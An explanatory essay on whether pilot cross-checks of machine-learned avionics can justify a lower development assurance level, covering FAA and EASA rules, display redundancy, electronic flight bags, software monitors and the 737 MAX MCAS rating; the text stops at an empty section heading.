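# Can human monitoring of a learned system justify a lower safety criticality rating?

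## How criticality ratings are set, and where a person enters the calculation

Safety-critical industries give software and equipment a criticality rating based on the harm that a failure could do. The rating determines how much analysis, testing and documentation a developer must complete before the product goes into service. Aviation uses five letters, and carmakers, process plants and makers of medical devices have their own schemes. Stricter ratings require a great deal of work, so developers look for reasons to claim a lower one. A common argument is that a person monitoring the system's output, perhaps by comparing it with a second display, would catch a mistake before it hurt anyone. Regulators sometimes accept this argument, which predates machine learning, but engineers disagree about how well it applies to systems that learn their behaviour from data.

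One example is Recommended Cruise Level, a function built by the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. It suggests a cruising altitude to pilots, who are free to ignore it. The best altitude depends on speed, weight, outside temperature and wind, according to *Preliminary Development and Flight Trials of a Cruise Altitude and Speed Optimization* (2018), which describes an earlier tool of the same kind. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how Recommended Cruise Level uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm.

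Suppose the network recommends an altitude too high for the aircraft's weight. A pilot who flew there without checking could end up with little margin above stalling speed. A pilot who compares the recommendation with the aircraft's performance data will probably reject it, wasting only a few seconds. The rating could be based on either outcome. In Collins's case it was based on the milder one, and the function has aviation's second-lowest criticality grade on the grounds that it only recommends and the pilot is always in the loop.

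### From a function to an assurance level

Engineers determine an aviation criticality rating through a functional hazard assessment early in the design. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, then identify how each could fail and how that would affect the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. This gives them a set of failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures. They judge each condition by its effect on people. At this stage, it makes no difference whether a neural network or a set of formulas will perform the function.

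The severity of the failure condition limits how often it may occur and sets the development assurance level (DAL), a letter from A (strictest) to E that indicates how rigorous development must be. Engineers first assign a level to the function (its FDAL), then use it to assign levels to the software and hardware items that carry out the function (their IDALs).

The severity classes and probabilities in the table come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one acceptable way to satisfy its safety rule for large aeroplanes. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) shows how the severities pair with levels A to D, and Green Hills Software (2025), a supplier of avionics operating systems, adds level E.

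| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
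| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The strictest limit, one in a billion flight hours, is a single failure condition's share of the limit for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed one hundredth of that total. If the whole fleet of an aircraft type flies 50 million hours, a catastrophic condition at this limit has about a one-in-twenty chance of ever occurring. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

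Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break. A software mistake is present from the day someone makes it, and engineers cannot run enough tests on a complex system to rule out every mistake. The assurance level is meant for such mistakes, and it measures how systematically the developer has searched for errors in requirements, design and implementation. A level D component may work well, but its developer has searched less thoroughly than a higher level would require.

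The search follows DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. According to Durand and colleagues, each requirement must be traceable to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results, so that nothing is missing and no code lacks a purpose. Higher levels require more of this evidence and stricter measures of how much of the code the tests have exercised.

Moving a machine learning system up a single level can take a lot of extra work. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), from the Technical University of Munich, builds on a neural network for reading airport signs that met level D, and uses two redundant, deliberately dissimilar networks to reach level C. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), level C is the highest level at which developers have shown learned systems to be compatible with conventional assurance, and only for select applications. A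 human check that moved a function from B to C would therefore save paperwork and also let developers use methods that have already been tried.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour developers have fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from French aerospace, rail and car companies, distinguishes it from a classical algorithm on the grounds that data, rather than instructions, determine its behaviour. The white paper covers only off-line supervised learning, in which the developer collects examples, each an input with the right answer attached, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numerical parameters of a function until its outputs are close to those answers. An example for the altitude adviser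 might consist of a weight, a speed, a temperature and a wind, together with the altitude that a trusted algorithm computes for them. Training ends before the system enters service. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) also assumes that the parameters stay frozen in operation.

Machine learning produces some error even if every line of code is correct. Delseny and colleagues identify three sources. The family of functions that the developer chose may not contain the true relation. The training examples are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not be the one that fits the world best. The optimisation may also stop before it finds the function that best fits the examples. In each case the component can give wrong answers without breaking down, because it is doing what its training made it do.

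A learned component's accuracy can depend heavily on its training examples. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report for the FAA and not FAA policy, analyses a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The system uses small neural networks that turn a camera image into two numbers, the distance from the centre line and the heading. One such network, trained on simulated afternoon images, had an error score of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on images of the same runway at night. At night it still returned two numbers in the same form. Engineers try to exclude such cases by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution.

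Learned components also break the traceability from requirements to implementation that assurance relies on, because a model may have millions of parameters, none of them derived from a requirement. Test coverage measures lose their meaning because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, and a single test case can therefore score 100%.

### Lost output, misleading output and warnings

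The FAA counts both loss of a function and malfunction as failures, and the two can differ widely in severity. If the altitude adviser's field goes blank, the pilot notices and chooses an altitude the usual way. A wrong altitude is a misleading output, since it looks valid and comes with no warning. For an advisory tool, a misleading output is nearly always worse than a blank one, and its rating depends on what the pilot does.

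The rating also depends on whether the system signals its own failure. Engineers call a failure annunciated if it does, and latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. The FAA treats warnings as safety functions because pilots rely on them to notice failures. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning must be extremely improbable (the 10⁻⁹ class). Engineers should also class the loss of the warning alone as a major failure condition unless they can show otherwise.

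Paul and colleagues apply these distinctions to their runway system. They assess loss of steering separately from incorrect steering and, one level down, missing position data separately from "hazardously misleading" position data. They rate all four as catastrophic, which requires level A. At the level of the network, they identify two causes. Image noise or tilt of a kind missing from the training data makes the network produce wrong numbers. When a filter in front of the network blocks an out-of-distribution input, the network produces no numbers.

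Such a filter replaces a misleading output with no output. On the runway this does not lower the severity, because both outcomes are catastrophic. It would help a lot with the altitude adviser, because a blank field does little harm and the pilot would have fewer bad suggestions to catch. The filter cannot stop bad answers to inputs that look ordinary, so the pilot still has to catch those.

### Two ways to count the pilot

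Certification engineers say that a safeguard, such as a pilot's action, gets "credit" when they are allowed to count it in working out a rating or a probability. A person can earn credit in two ways.

On the severity route, the person's response makes the outcome milder. The FAA lists the crew's ability to recognise a failure and temper its effects among the "alleviating" factors in classification, but it does not accept crew action in place of sound design. The severity definitions already assume some crew competence, since a minor failure condition is one that requires only crew actions well within the crew's capabilities. The altitude adviser got its level D by this route. Paul and colleagues do not use this route for the runway system. They assume level A whether or not a human can override the autopilot, because a failure could be catastrophic either way. That is weak evidence of how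 a regulator would decide, since they also wanted a level A case as a hard test of their method.

On the probability route, the person makes the bad outcome rarer but no less severe. Engineers routinely use equipment in the same way. In an example from the FAA, a catastrophe needs two faults, one of them latent and present for a thousandth of the time. The other may then occur about once in a million flight hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ gives the required 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a pilot replaces one of the two devices, the calculation needs the pilot's miss rate, which is the share of the system's errors that the pilot fails to notice or correct in time. The FAA does not currently consider such figures feasible for crews, so its analyses treat a pilot's response as either accomplished or not.

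In aviation, the severity of the outcome determines the assurance level. Making a bad outcome rarer helps a developer meet the probability target but does not lower the level. To justify a lower level on account of the pilot, a developer has to show that the pilot makes the outcome less severe.

Trouble starts when an analysis uses both routes for the same pilot. Take some invented figures. A learned component gives a wrong output once in 10,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the error goes unnoticed, a hazardous condition follows. If the pilot catches it, a major condition remains, because the correction takes a lot of attention at a busy moment. The pilot misses one error in a hundred. An honest analysis has two entries:

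- a major condition at just under 10⁻⁴ per hour, against a target of 10⁻⁵;
- a hazardous condition at 10⁻⁶ per hour, against a target of 10⁻⁷.

The design misses both targets by a factor of about ten. If an engineer classes the error as major because the pilot will catch it, and then divides its frequency by a hundred for the same reason, the worksheet shows a major condition at 10⁻⁶, well inside the target of 10⁻⁵, and the function drops from level B to level C. The 10⁻⁶ figure is correct, but it is the frequency of errors the pilot misses, which are hazardous rather than major.

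Let *p* be the rate of errors, *m* the miss rate, and *T* the target for each severity. The design has to satisfy both *p*(1 − *m*) ≤ *T*(caught) and *pm* ≤ *T*(missed). Double counting replaces both conditions with *pm* ≤ *T*(caught), which is easier to meet than either. The FAA's guidance partly guards against this by requiring engineers who count on crew action to also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

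### The argument for credit, in five premises

The case for a lower rating says that the model may be wrong, but a person stands between its output and any harm, so only the harm that gets past the person should count. That conclusion needs all of the following:

1. The person will notice the error.
2. The person will notice it in time.
3. Ordinary skill is enough to correct it.
4. The check does not share the model's fault.
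5. The developer has evidence for all of this, for the system in question.

The altitude adviser does better on some of these than on others. A suggestion far above what the aircraft can reach will stand out, but one that is 2,000 feet off the best level may only waste fuel and may not look wrong. Pilots are therefore most reliable at noticing gross errors. That helps if only gross errors are dangerous, though a developer would have to show this. Pilots have plenty of time to respond in cruise and very little on a runway just after touchdown. Declining a suggestion takes little skill, whereas steering a fast-moving aircraft back to the centre line takes much more.

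The fourth premise, which is easy to overlook, is that the safeguards are independent, so that what makes one fail does not also make the other fail. For example, a pilot might check the suggestion against the flight management computer when someone has typed in the wrong weight before departure. If both calculations use that weight, both will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will reassure the pilot. For equipment, the FAA treats any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

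Evidence for the fifth premise has to come from the system itself, because different learned components make different mistakes. Pilots who caught one network's bad suggestions in a simulator trial may not catch those of a successor trained on new data, even with the same screen and procedure.

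## When aviation counts pilot action, cross-checks and alternate displays

Aviation regulators let manufacturers count on pilots if the task is reasonable. For large aeroplanes, the conditions are in the FAA's 2024 circular on system safety and in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a collection of rules and guidance on aircraft equipment from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The two agencies differ little on crew action. Manufacturers must follow the rules, but they can depart from the guidance by proposing another way to show that their design is safe.

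### What a crew action needs in order to count

Suppose a fuel pipe starts to leak in cruise. The leak does little harm at first and becomes dangerous only if the pilots do nothing. An engineer who wants to rely on the pilots has to evaluate what information they get, how complicated the response is and how long they have. Under the FAA's guidance, the response must not jeopardise their other safety tasks or require exceptional skill or strength. If the evaluation shows that the pilots can respond in time and within these limits, the manufacturer may take credit for the response in both its qualitative and its numerical analyses.

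The manufacturer also has to verify that the aircraft gives the indication, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. EASA lists the same checks. For the first check, the FAA wants the sensors and logic to detect the situation every time, across different causes, phases of flight and weather. For the leak, this means the aircraft has to detect it whichever pipe has failed, in a climb as well as in level flight. At this stage engineers may assume the warning system is working, since they assess its failure separately.

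The FAA expects manufacturers to consult engineers, pilots and human factors experts on whether pilots will recognise the indication and respond properly. It also expects them to consider service experience and, if the situation is complex, to confirm the result in a simulator or in flight. If the crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer has to work out what would happen and then change the task or the system.

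Smoke, acceleration, lost communications or several failures at once can also make a simple action hard. A pilot who could easily isolate a leaking tank on an otherwise normal flight may struggle to do it while dealing with an engine fire. The FAA therefore tells engineers to weigh factors that make a failure worse, such as bad weather, along with those that make it milder.

### Why a qualifying action counts as certain

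If pilots will recognise the indication and the response does not overload them, the FAA lets the analysis treat the response as successfully accomplished. This amounts to setting the miss rate *m* to zero, so the condition for missed errors, *pm* ≤ *T*(missed), holds no matter how often the error occurs or how bad a miss would be.

Pilots sometimes miss clear warnings, so this does not literally describe them. It follows from the FAA's view that it is not feasible to quantify crew error. A made-up number could be worse than a careful judgement. The approach works well for simple responses to obvious warnings, but it cannot distinguish a good human check from an excellent one. In the earlier example, a crew that missed one error in a hundred left a hazardous condition at ten times its target rate. A crew that missed one in ten thousand would be well below that target, yet both crews could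 pass the same review.

The analysis includes no probability for a missed error, but the requirement to consider a late response or none partly compensates for this. If the result would be severe, the manufacturer must warn the crew, so the missed error still affects the design.

The FAA's position has changed fairly little since 1988. The previous version of its circular, in force until 2024, already referred to the time available, other safety tasks and exceptional skill or strength. It said that manufacturers could take "full credit" for reasonable crew tasks. The 2024 version omits that phrase, but a qualifying action still counts as done.

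The changes mostly concern evidence. Under the 2024 version, credit should be consistent with service experience and human factors evaluations. That version also includes the steps for verifying indications and responses, and adds pilot response time to the list of things to consider. It is the first of the two to explicitly mention crew action as an alleviating factor, with a warning against using it in place of good design. In 1988 manufacturers could leave a response out of the flight manual if it was normal airmanship. They now have to make sure the manual contains every crew action they relied on to justify a classification.

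Some of this comes from the US Congress. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it told the FAA to emphasise documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA published the new circular together with a rule change, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), that standardises the safety criteria across several kinds of aircraft system.

FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports on a proposed memorandum from EASA, the European aviation regulator, which says that most applicants for certification do nothing systematic and structured to show that their assumptions about crews are valid. EASA had also seen crews behave differently from what manufacturers had assumed. It proposes a documented analysis of how pilots recognise, diagnose and respond to a failure, focused mainly on cases where the crew's response lowers the severity. A separate EASA memorandum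 covers identifying crew behaviour in service that departs from the certification assumptions and assessing its consequences for safety, which helps to establish whether the aircraft has an unsafe condition.

*Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), describes a method that rates the severity of a crew error first without mitigations and then with them. If engineers did the same for equipment failures that pilots are supposed to catch, reviewers could see which ratings depend on the crew, which they can't tell from a single final rating.

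### The duty to warn and the rule on human error

Section 25.1309(c) of both the American and European rules requires that pilots get information about unsafe system operating conditions in time to correct them. The FAA interprets an unsafe condition as one that would contribute significantly to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome if the crew did not detect and deal with it. A design that relies on pilots to prevent such an outcome must therefore inform them of the problem.

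The information can come from an indicator, an alert or the aircraft itself, as when the airframe shakes before a stall. If pilots have to act immediately, a warning must come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the catastrophe. Designers also have to limit false alarms. They may suppress an alert during take-off, for example, if reacting to it then would be more dangerous than waiting.

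FAA guidance says that periodic crew checks for hidden failures should not replace practical and reliable automatic monitoring. The FAA put this more strongly in 1988, when it said that such a substitution did not comply with the rule. It added that crew checks have no value against a catastrophic failure that happens suddenly and without warning. Pilots thus get most of their credit for responding to problems that the aircraft alerts them to, and much less for finding problems themselves.

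Fuel gauges show how regulators deal with an instrument that could mislead. Pilots regularly compare the fuel remaining with the amount they planned to have, but if the gauge reads too high, this check may not reveal the error until an engine stops. EASA therefore does not rely on pilots to notice it. It requires a separate low-fuel alert for any tank that should not run dry, triggered when about 30 minutes of cruise fuel remain. No single failure may affect both the gauge and the alert, and the safety analysis must cover a gauge that reads high.

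Section 25.1302, the other relevant rule, concerns design that leads people into mistakes. Pilots must have the controls and information their tasks need, presented clearly and with suitable precision. The equipment must behave predictably, let pilots intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage their own errors. The rule assumes a qualified crew acting in good faith, and its error-management requirement does not cover errors of skill in manual flying.

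According to EASA's guidance, regulators used to accept some designs that they knew contributed to crew error, on the grounds that training or procedures would make up for it. EASA now considers that reasoning often inappropriate. This precedent is relevant to lowering a rating because of an instruction such as "always check this value", which also relies on procedure to make up for a known weakness in the design. The rule itself, section 25.1302, is open to some disagreement. CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018), from a group of certification authorities, notes that they interpreted the section differently even though they had agreed on a common text.

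### What a second display is worth

Alternate displays are a familiar form of cross-check. In a typical airliner, each pilot has a primary flight display that shows the aircraft's attitude (how far the nose is up or down and how far the wings are banked), speed and altitude. A smaller standby instrument shows the same quantities. Pilots flying in cloud cannot see the horizon, so losing or misreading the attitude information can quickly be fatal.

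The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014) gives example safety objectives for such failures, expressed as probabilities. The table shows the objectives for attitude and the severity that matches each.

| Attitude failure | Required probability | Matching severity |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots lose their primary displays, standby works | Remote to extremely remote | Major to hazardous |
| All displays lost, including the standby | Extremely improbable | Catastrophic |
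| One primary display is misleading | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
| Both primary displays are misleading | Extremely improbable | Catastrophic |
| The standby display is misleading | Remote | Major |

If one pilot's screen goes blank, the failure is obvious and the other pilot can take over. A misleading value on the same screen is hazardous because the pilot may follow it for a while before anyone notices.

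To illustrate the effect of each extra instrument with invented numbers, suppose that an attitude sensor gives a wrong value without warning once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour).

1. With a single sensor and display, a wrong value in cloud could be catastrophic. The rate is 10,000 times too high, and a single failure may not cause a catastrophe anyway.
2. A second display with its own sensor gives the other pilot a correct picture. A wrong value on one side is now hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷. One side or the other is wrong at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the design still fails by a factor of 200.
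3. An automatic comparison alerts the pilots when the two sides disagree. If the comparison is out of action a thousandth of the time, unannounced errors on one side fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the target.
4. A standby instrument with a third sensor helps the pilots work out which side is wrong, since the alert only tells them that the two sides differ. It also lets them keep flying if both primary displays go blank, and that is how it changes this failure from catastrophic to somewhere between major and hazardous.

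If the two primary sensors are independent, the rate at which both are wrong in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰, below the catastrophic limit. EASA's guidance on attitude displays requires much the same as step 3. Displaying a dangerously incorrect attitude without a warning should be extremely remote, and the warning can come from a comparison. EASA generally treats an error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll as dangerous.

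Now suppose that both primary displays use the same sensor. When the sensor fails, the displays still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the fault, and the rate of a catastrophic condition returns to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The second display still helps if a screen breaks. Because its benefit depends on the failure, a developer cannot claim a general reduction for having one.

The standby instrument does not change the class when both primary displays are misleading, even though it may be showing the correct attitude. This is probably because the pilots have no reason to check it. They see two large displays in agreement, no alert, and perhaps a small instrument off to one side that disagrees. The FAA gives the standby a lot of credit when the primary displays have visibly failed, but none here, where pilots would have to consult it on their own initiative. A developer who argues that pilots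 can check a learned component's output against another screen is usually in the second situation.

Airspeed follows a similar pattern, with stall and overspeed warnings as an extra safeguard. The FAA's example of a catastrophic error is misleading airspeed on both primary displays combined with the loss of either warning. A working warning can save pilots who believe a wrong airspeed, provided the same fault has not disabled it. EASA therefore does not allow a single fault to both mislead the pilots about airspeed and push the overspeed warning outside its tolerance, unless the aircraft's own behaviour gives a warning.

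Two Boeing 757 accidents in 1996 show what can go wrong with alternate displays. On Birgenair flight 301, a blocked probe made the captain's airspeed reading wrong, but the first officer's independent reading was right. The captain noticed a problem during take-off, but the aircraft had no direct alert for disagreeing airspeeds, and the crew did not settle on the correct reading. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On Aeroperú flight 603, a maintenance worker had left tape over the ports that measure outside air pressure, which made the altitude and airspeed readings unreliable. The pilots asked air traffic control for their altitude, but the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own transponder. The transponder used the same faulty data, so the figure seemed to confirm the cockpit reading. All 70 people aboard died.

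### Electronic flight bags

Electronic flight bags are the clearest case of a low rating paired with crew cross-checks. They are usually tablets that replace the paper charts, manuals and performance tables pilots used to carry. Their software can also calculate take-off speeds and engine thrust from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather.

The FAA's 2017 circular AC 120-76D allows two types of application on electronic flight bags. Failure of a Type A application has no safety effect, and failure of a Type B application is at worst a minor failure condition. Type B includes performance calculations, which operators need specific authorisation to use. An application may not replace equipment that the regulations require on board, so the installed instruments remain available as a reference.

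The FAA allows a function on the device only if its failure would be no worse than minor, so cross-checking alone does not explain these applications' low class. But a wrong take-off speed seems minor only if someone is likely to notice it. Airlines commonly have both pilots do the calculation separately, compare the answers, and check them against the flight management computer. Without such procedures, a wrong result could cause the aircraft to lift off at too low a speed or run out of runway.

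That is nearly what happened to Emirates flight 407 in Melbourne in 2009. The crew had entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes into the electronic flight bag instead of 362.9 tonnes, and the calculator correctly produced thrust and speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes too light. Several checks failed to catch the mistake. The tail struck the runway, and the aircraft hit lights and an antenna beyond the runway end before climbing away. Nobody was hurt.

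The software had not failed, which supports the minor rating, because stricter development of the calculator would not have stopped a pilot from typing the wrong number. But the accident also shows that a wrong take-off calculation can do much more than slightly reduce the safety margin if the checks fail. The FAA's standard for installed systems includes considering what happens when the crew does not act, and by that standard the error looks more serious than minor. The minor rating is easier to defend for a chart viewer, where the worst error is usually a missing or outdated page that pilots can replace from another source.

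### How an automatic monitor earns a lower level

Engineers can also use a machine to catch another machine's errors. DO-178C, the airborne software standard, calls this safety monitoring. A monitor checks a function for a specific kind of failure and typically disconnects the function or removes its output when it finds one, so the pilots get no output instead of a misleading one. If losing the function is less serious than misleading output from it, developers may build the monitored software to the lower level associated with the loss.

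Consider a function whose wrong output would be catastrophic and whose loss would be major. Without a monitor it needs level A. With a suitable monitor, the function can go down to level C. DO-178C attaches three conditions:

- The monitor takes the level of the most severe failure condition of the function it watches, which here is level A.
- Its fault coverage has to be good enough that it detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions.
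- The failure that causes the dangerous condition must not also disable the monitor or the mechanism that acts on it.

The level A work moves to the monitor. This is worthwhile if the monitor is much simpler than the function. A program that checks whether a recommended altitude is above the aircraft's ceiling can be a few lines long even if the program that chooses the altitude is very large. Monitoring does not help if losing the function is as bad as getting a wrong answer from it. Both were catastrophic in the runway steering system that Paul and colleagues analysed for the FAA.

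ARP4754B, the 2023 edition of the aerospace industry's guidelines for developing aircraft and systems, covers the wider case in which several functions or items, together called a functional failure set, would all have to go wrong before a failure condition occurs. If an error in one item alone can cause a catastrophe, that item needs level A. If it takes errors in two independent members of the set, the developer can build one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. For a hazardous condition, the developer can build one to level B and the other to at least level D, or both to level C. The lower-level member must also meet whatever level its own errors would require in any other failure condition.

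To be independent, the two members should perform different functions or work from different requirements, so that one mistake in deciding what the system should do does not affect both. Their development should also differ enough that the same design or coding mistake is unlikely to appear in both. Running copies of one program on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against a bug in the program. EASA, referring to the previous edition, ARP4754A, accepts that developers can use this kind of architecture when they assign levels. The runway sign reader mentioned earlier applies the idea to machine learning by using two dissimilar networks.

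### Why a pilot does not qualify as a monitor

An engineer might try to include the pilot in this scheme by drawing a diagram in which a catastrophe needs both a wrong output from a learned component and a pilot who fails to notice it. The pilot could then count as the level A member, and the component could drop to level C.

The scheme cannot include a pilot. EASA defines an item as a hardware or software element with bounded and well-defined interfaces. A pilot has a licence, training and experience, but no requirements that an engineer could trace to an implementation, so a pilot cannot meet level A. If the engineer removes the pilot from the diagram, the component is the only member left and needs level A itself.

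The other conditions for a monitor are just as hard for a pilot to meet. Engineers can feed faults into a monitor and measure how many it detects, but the FAA does not accept a corresponding figure for pilots. A software monitor also compares a value with a limit thousands of times per flight, even when the crew is tired or busy, while pilots do not watch any one value continuously. The independence of the pilot's check is also doubtful when the pilot's idea of the right answer comes from the display being checked or from other instruments that share its sensors.

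Oddly, an automatic monitor for a catastrophic error has to meet level A and have its fault coverage assessed, while a pilot's response only has to pass an expert review, after which the analysis can assume that it always succeeds. Pilots are much more flexible than monitors and can deal with problems that no designer anticipated. That is a good reason to have pilots, but a weaker reason to assume that they will spot one wrong number among many plausible ones.

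The imbalance causes fewer problems if the aircraft detects the error and the pilot responds, an arrangement the warning rules already favour. The warning then has its own safety requirements, and a simulator trial can test the pilot's response reasonably well. For the altitude adviser, a conventional program could compare each suggestion with the aircraft's performance limits and block those that are too high. The level of that program would depend on how dangerous an excessive altitude is. Developers could then argue that the neural network needs only a low level because its remaining errors mostly waste fuel, without relying on a pilot to notice that an ordinary-looking number is wrong.

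## The 737 MAX as a test of counted pilot response

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a safety rating that depended on an assumed human response. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The case is still relevant to learned components because its rating relied on pilots, and investigators could compare the response that Boeing and the FAA had counted on with what three crews did.

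### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing added MCAS to counter this nose-up push. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle exceeded a threshold, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

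Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. This weakness is a main theme of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the largest movement it could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

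Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column. It therefore relied much less on pilot response than the MAX version did.

### The rating and the reaction it assumed

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation, including movement to the full extent of the system's authority, as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres an airliner uses in ordinary service. This meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure as rigorously as a hazardous one. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, a major rating required neither a fault tree nor a failure modes and effects analysis, two standard ways of tracing how a component's failure leads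 to an accident.

Because Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with unintended activation, it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, which also made the single sensor acceptable. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have required a second sensor or some other protection.

In 2019, Boeing gave the NTSB its reasons for the major rating. It said pilots would readily notice the unintended movement from the trim wheel turning beside them, the change in flight path or the extra force on the control column. They could return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a failure they had trained for, and follow the procedure of holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, setting two cutout switches to disconnect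 the electric trim, and trimming by hand.

Boeing took its assumed pilot response time from FAA guidance. The House Committee reported that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. Indonesian investigators put the figure at three seconds, according to the website AirlineRatings, perhaps because they did not count the time needed to notice the failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification, found no studies to support the times in the guidance and noted that pilots in past accidents had often taken significantly longer.

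Boeing had evidence that a slower response could be disastrous. In 2012 it tested two pilots in a simulator with a stabiliser runaway during a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot gradually tightens the turn. One pilot, with help from the other crew member, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds, and the engineers judged the failure hazardous. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the condition catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. An engineer then asked colleagues whether to keep the hazardous rating or raise it to catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow.

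The House Committee found the ten-second result in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no record that Boeing had given it to the FAA. The test took place outside the normal flight envelope, so it does not directly contradict the major rating, but it does show that a delay of about six seconds could raise the severity by a class. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee he had always known that a runaway would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. But in the test, the slower pilot did intervene, and he was a professional test pilot in a simulator.

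### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off as the nose lifted. The left airspeed and altitude readings were also lower than the right ones. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

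On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The stick shaker activated, a master caution alert came on, and the instruments gave conflicting readings. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected this. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The recorded data suggest that they turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people aboard.

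These details come from preliminary accident reports, which the NTSB used. They show that both crews did part of what Boeing had assumed by trimming against MCAS within seconds. But this stopped MCAS for only five seconds, because the sensor was still reporting a high angle of attack.

| What Boeing concluded | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise unintended trim | The stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings competed for the crews' attention, and neither accident crew performed the runaway procedure at the first activation |
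| The column alone, or the trim, can restore level flight | Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two activations without any correction |
| Pilots recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway | MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts that stopped and started again |

The pilots also did not know which system they were counteracting. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, arguing that the system operated far outside normal conditions, and the FAA agreed. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to use the runaway procedure when certain warnings appeared, but it left out the name MCAS because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse them. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months after the order.

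### What the simulator tests left out

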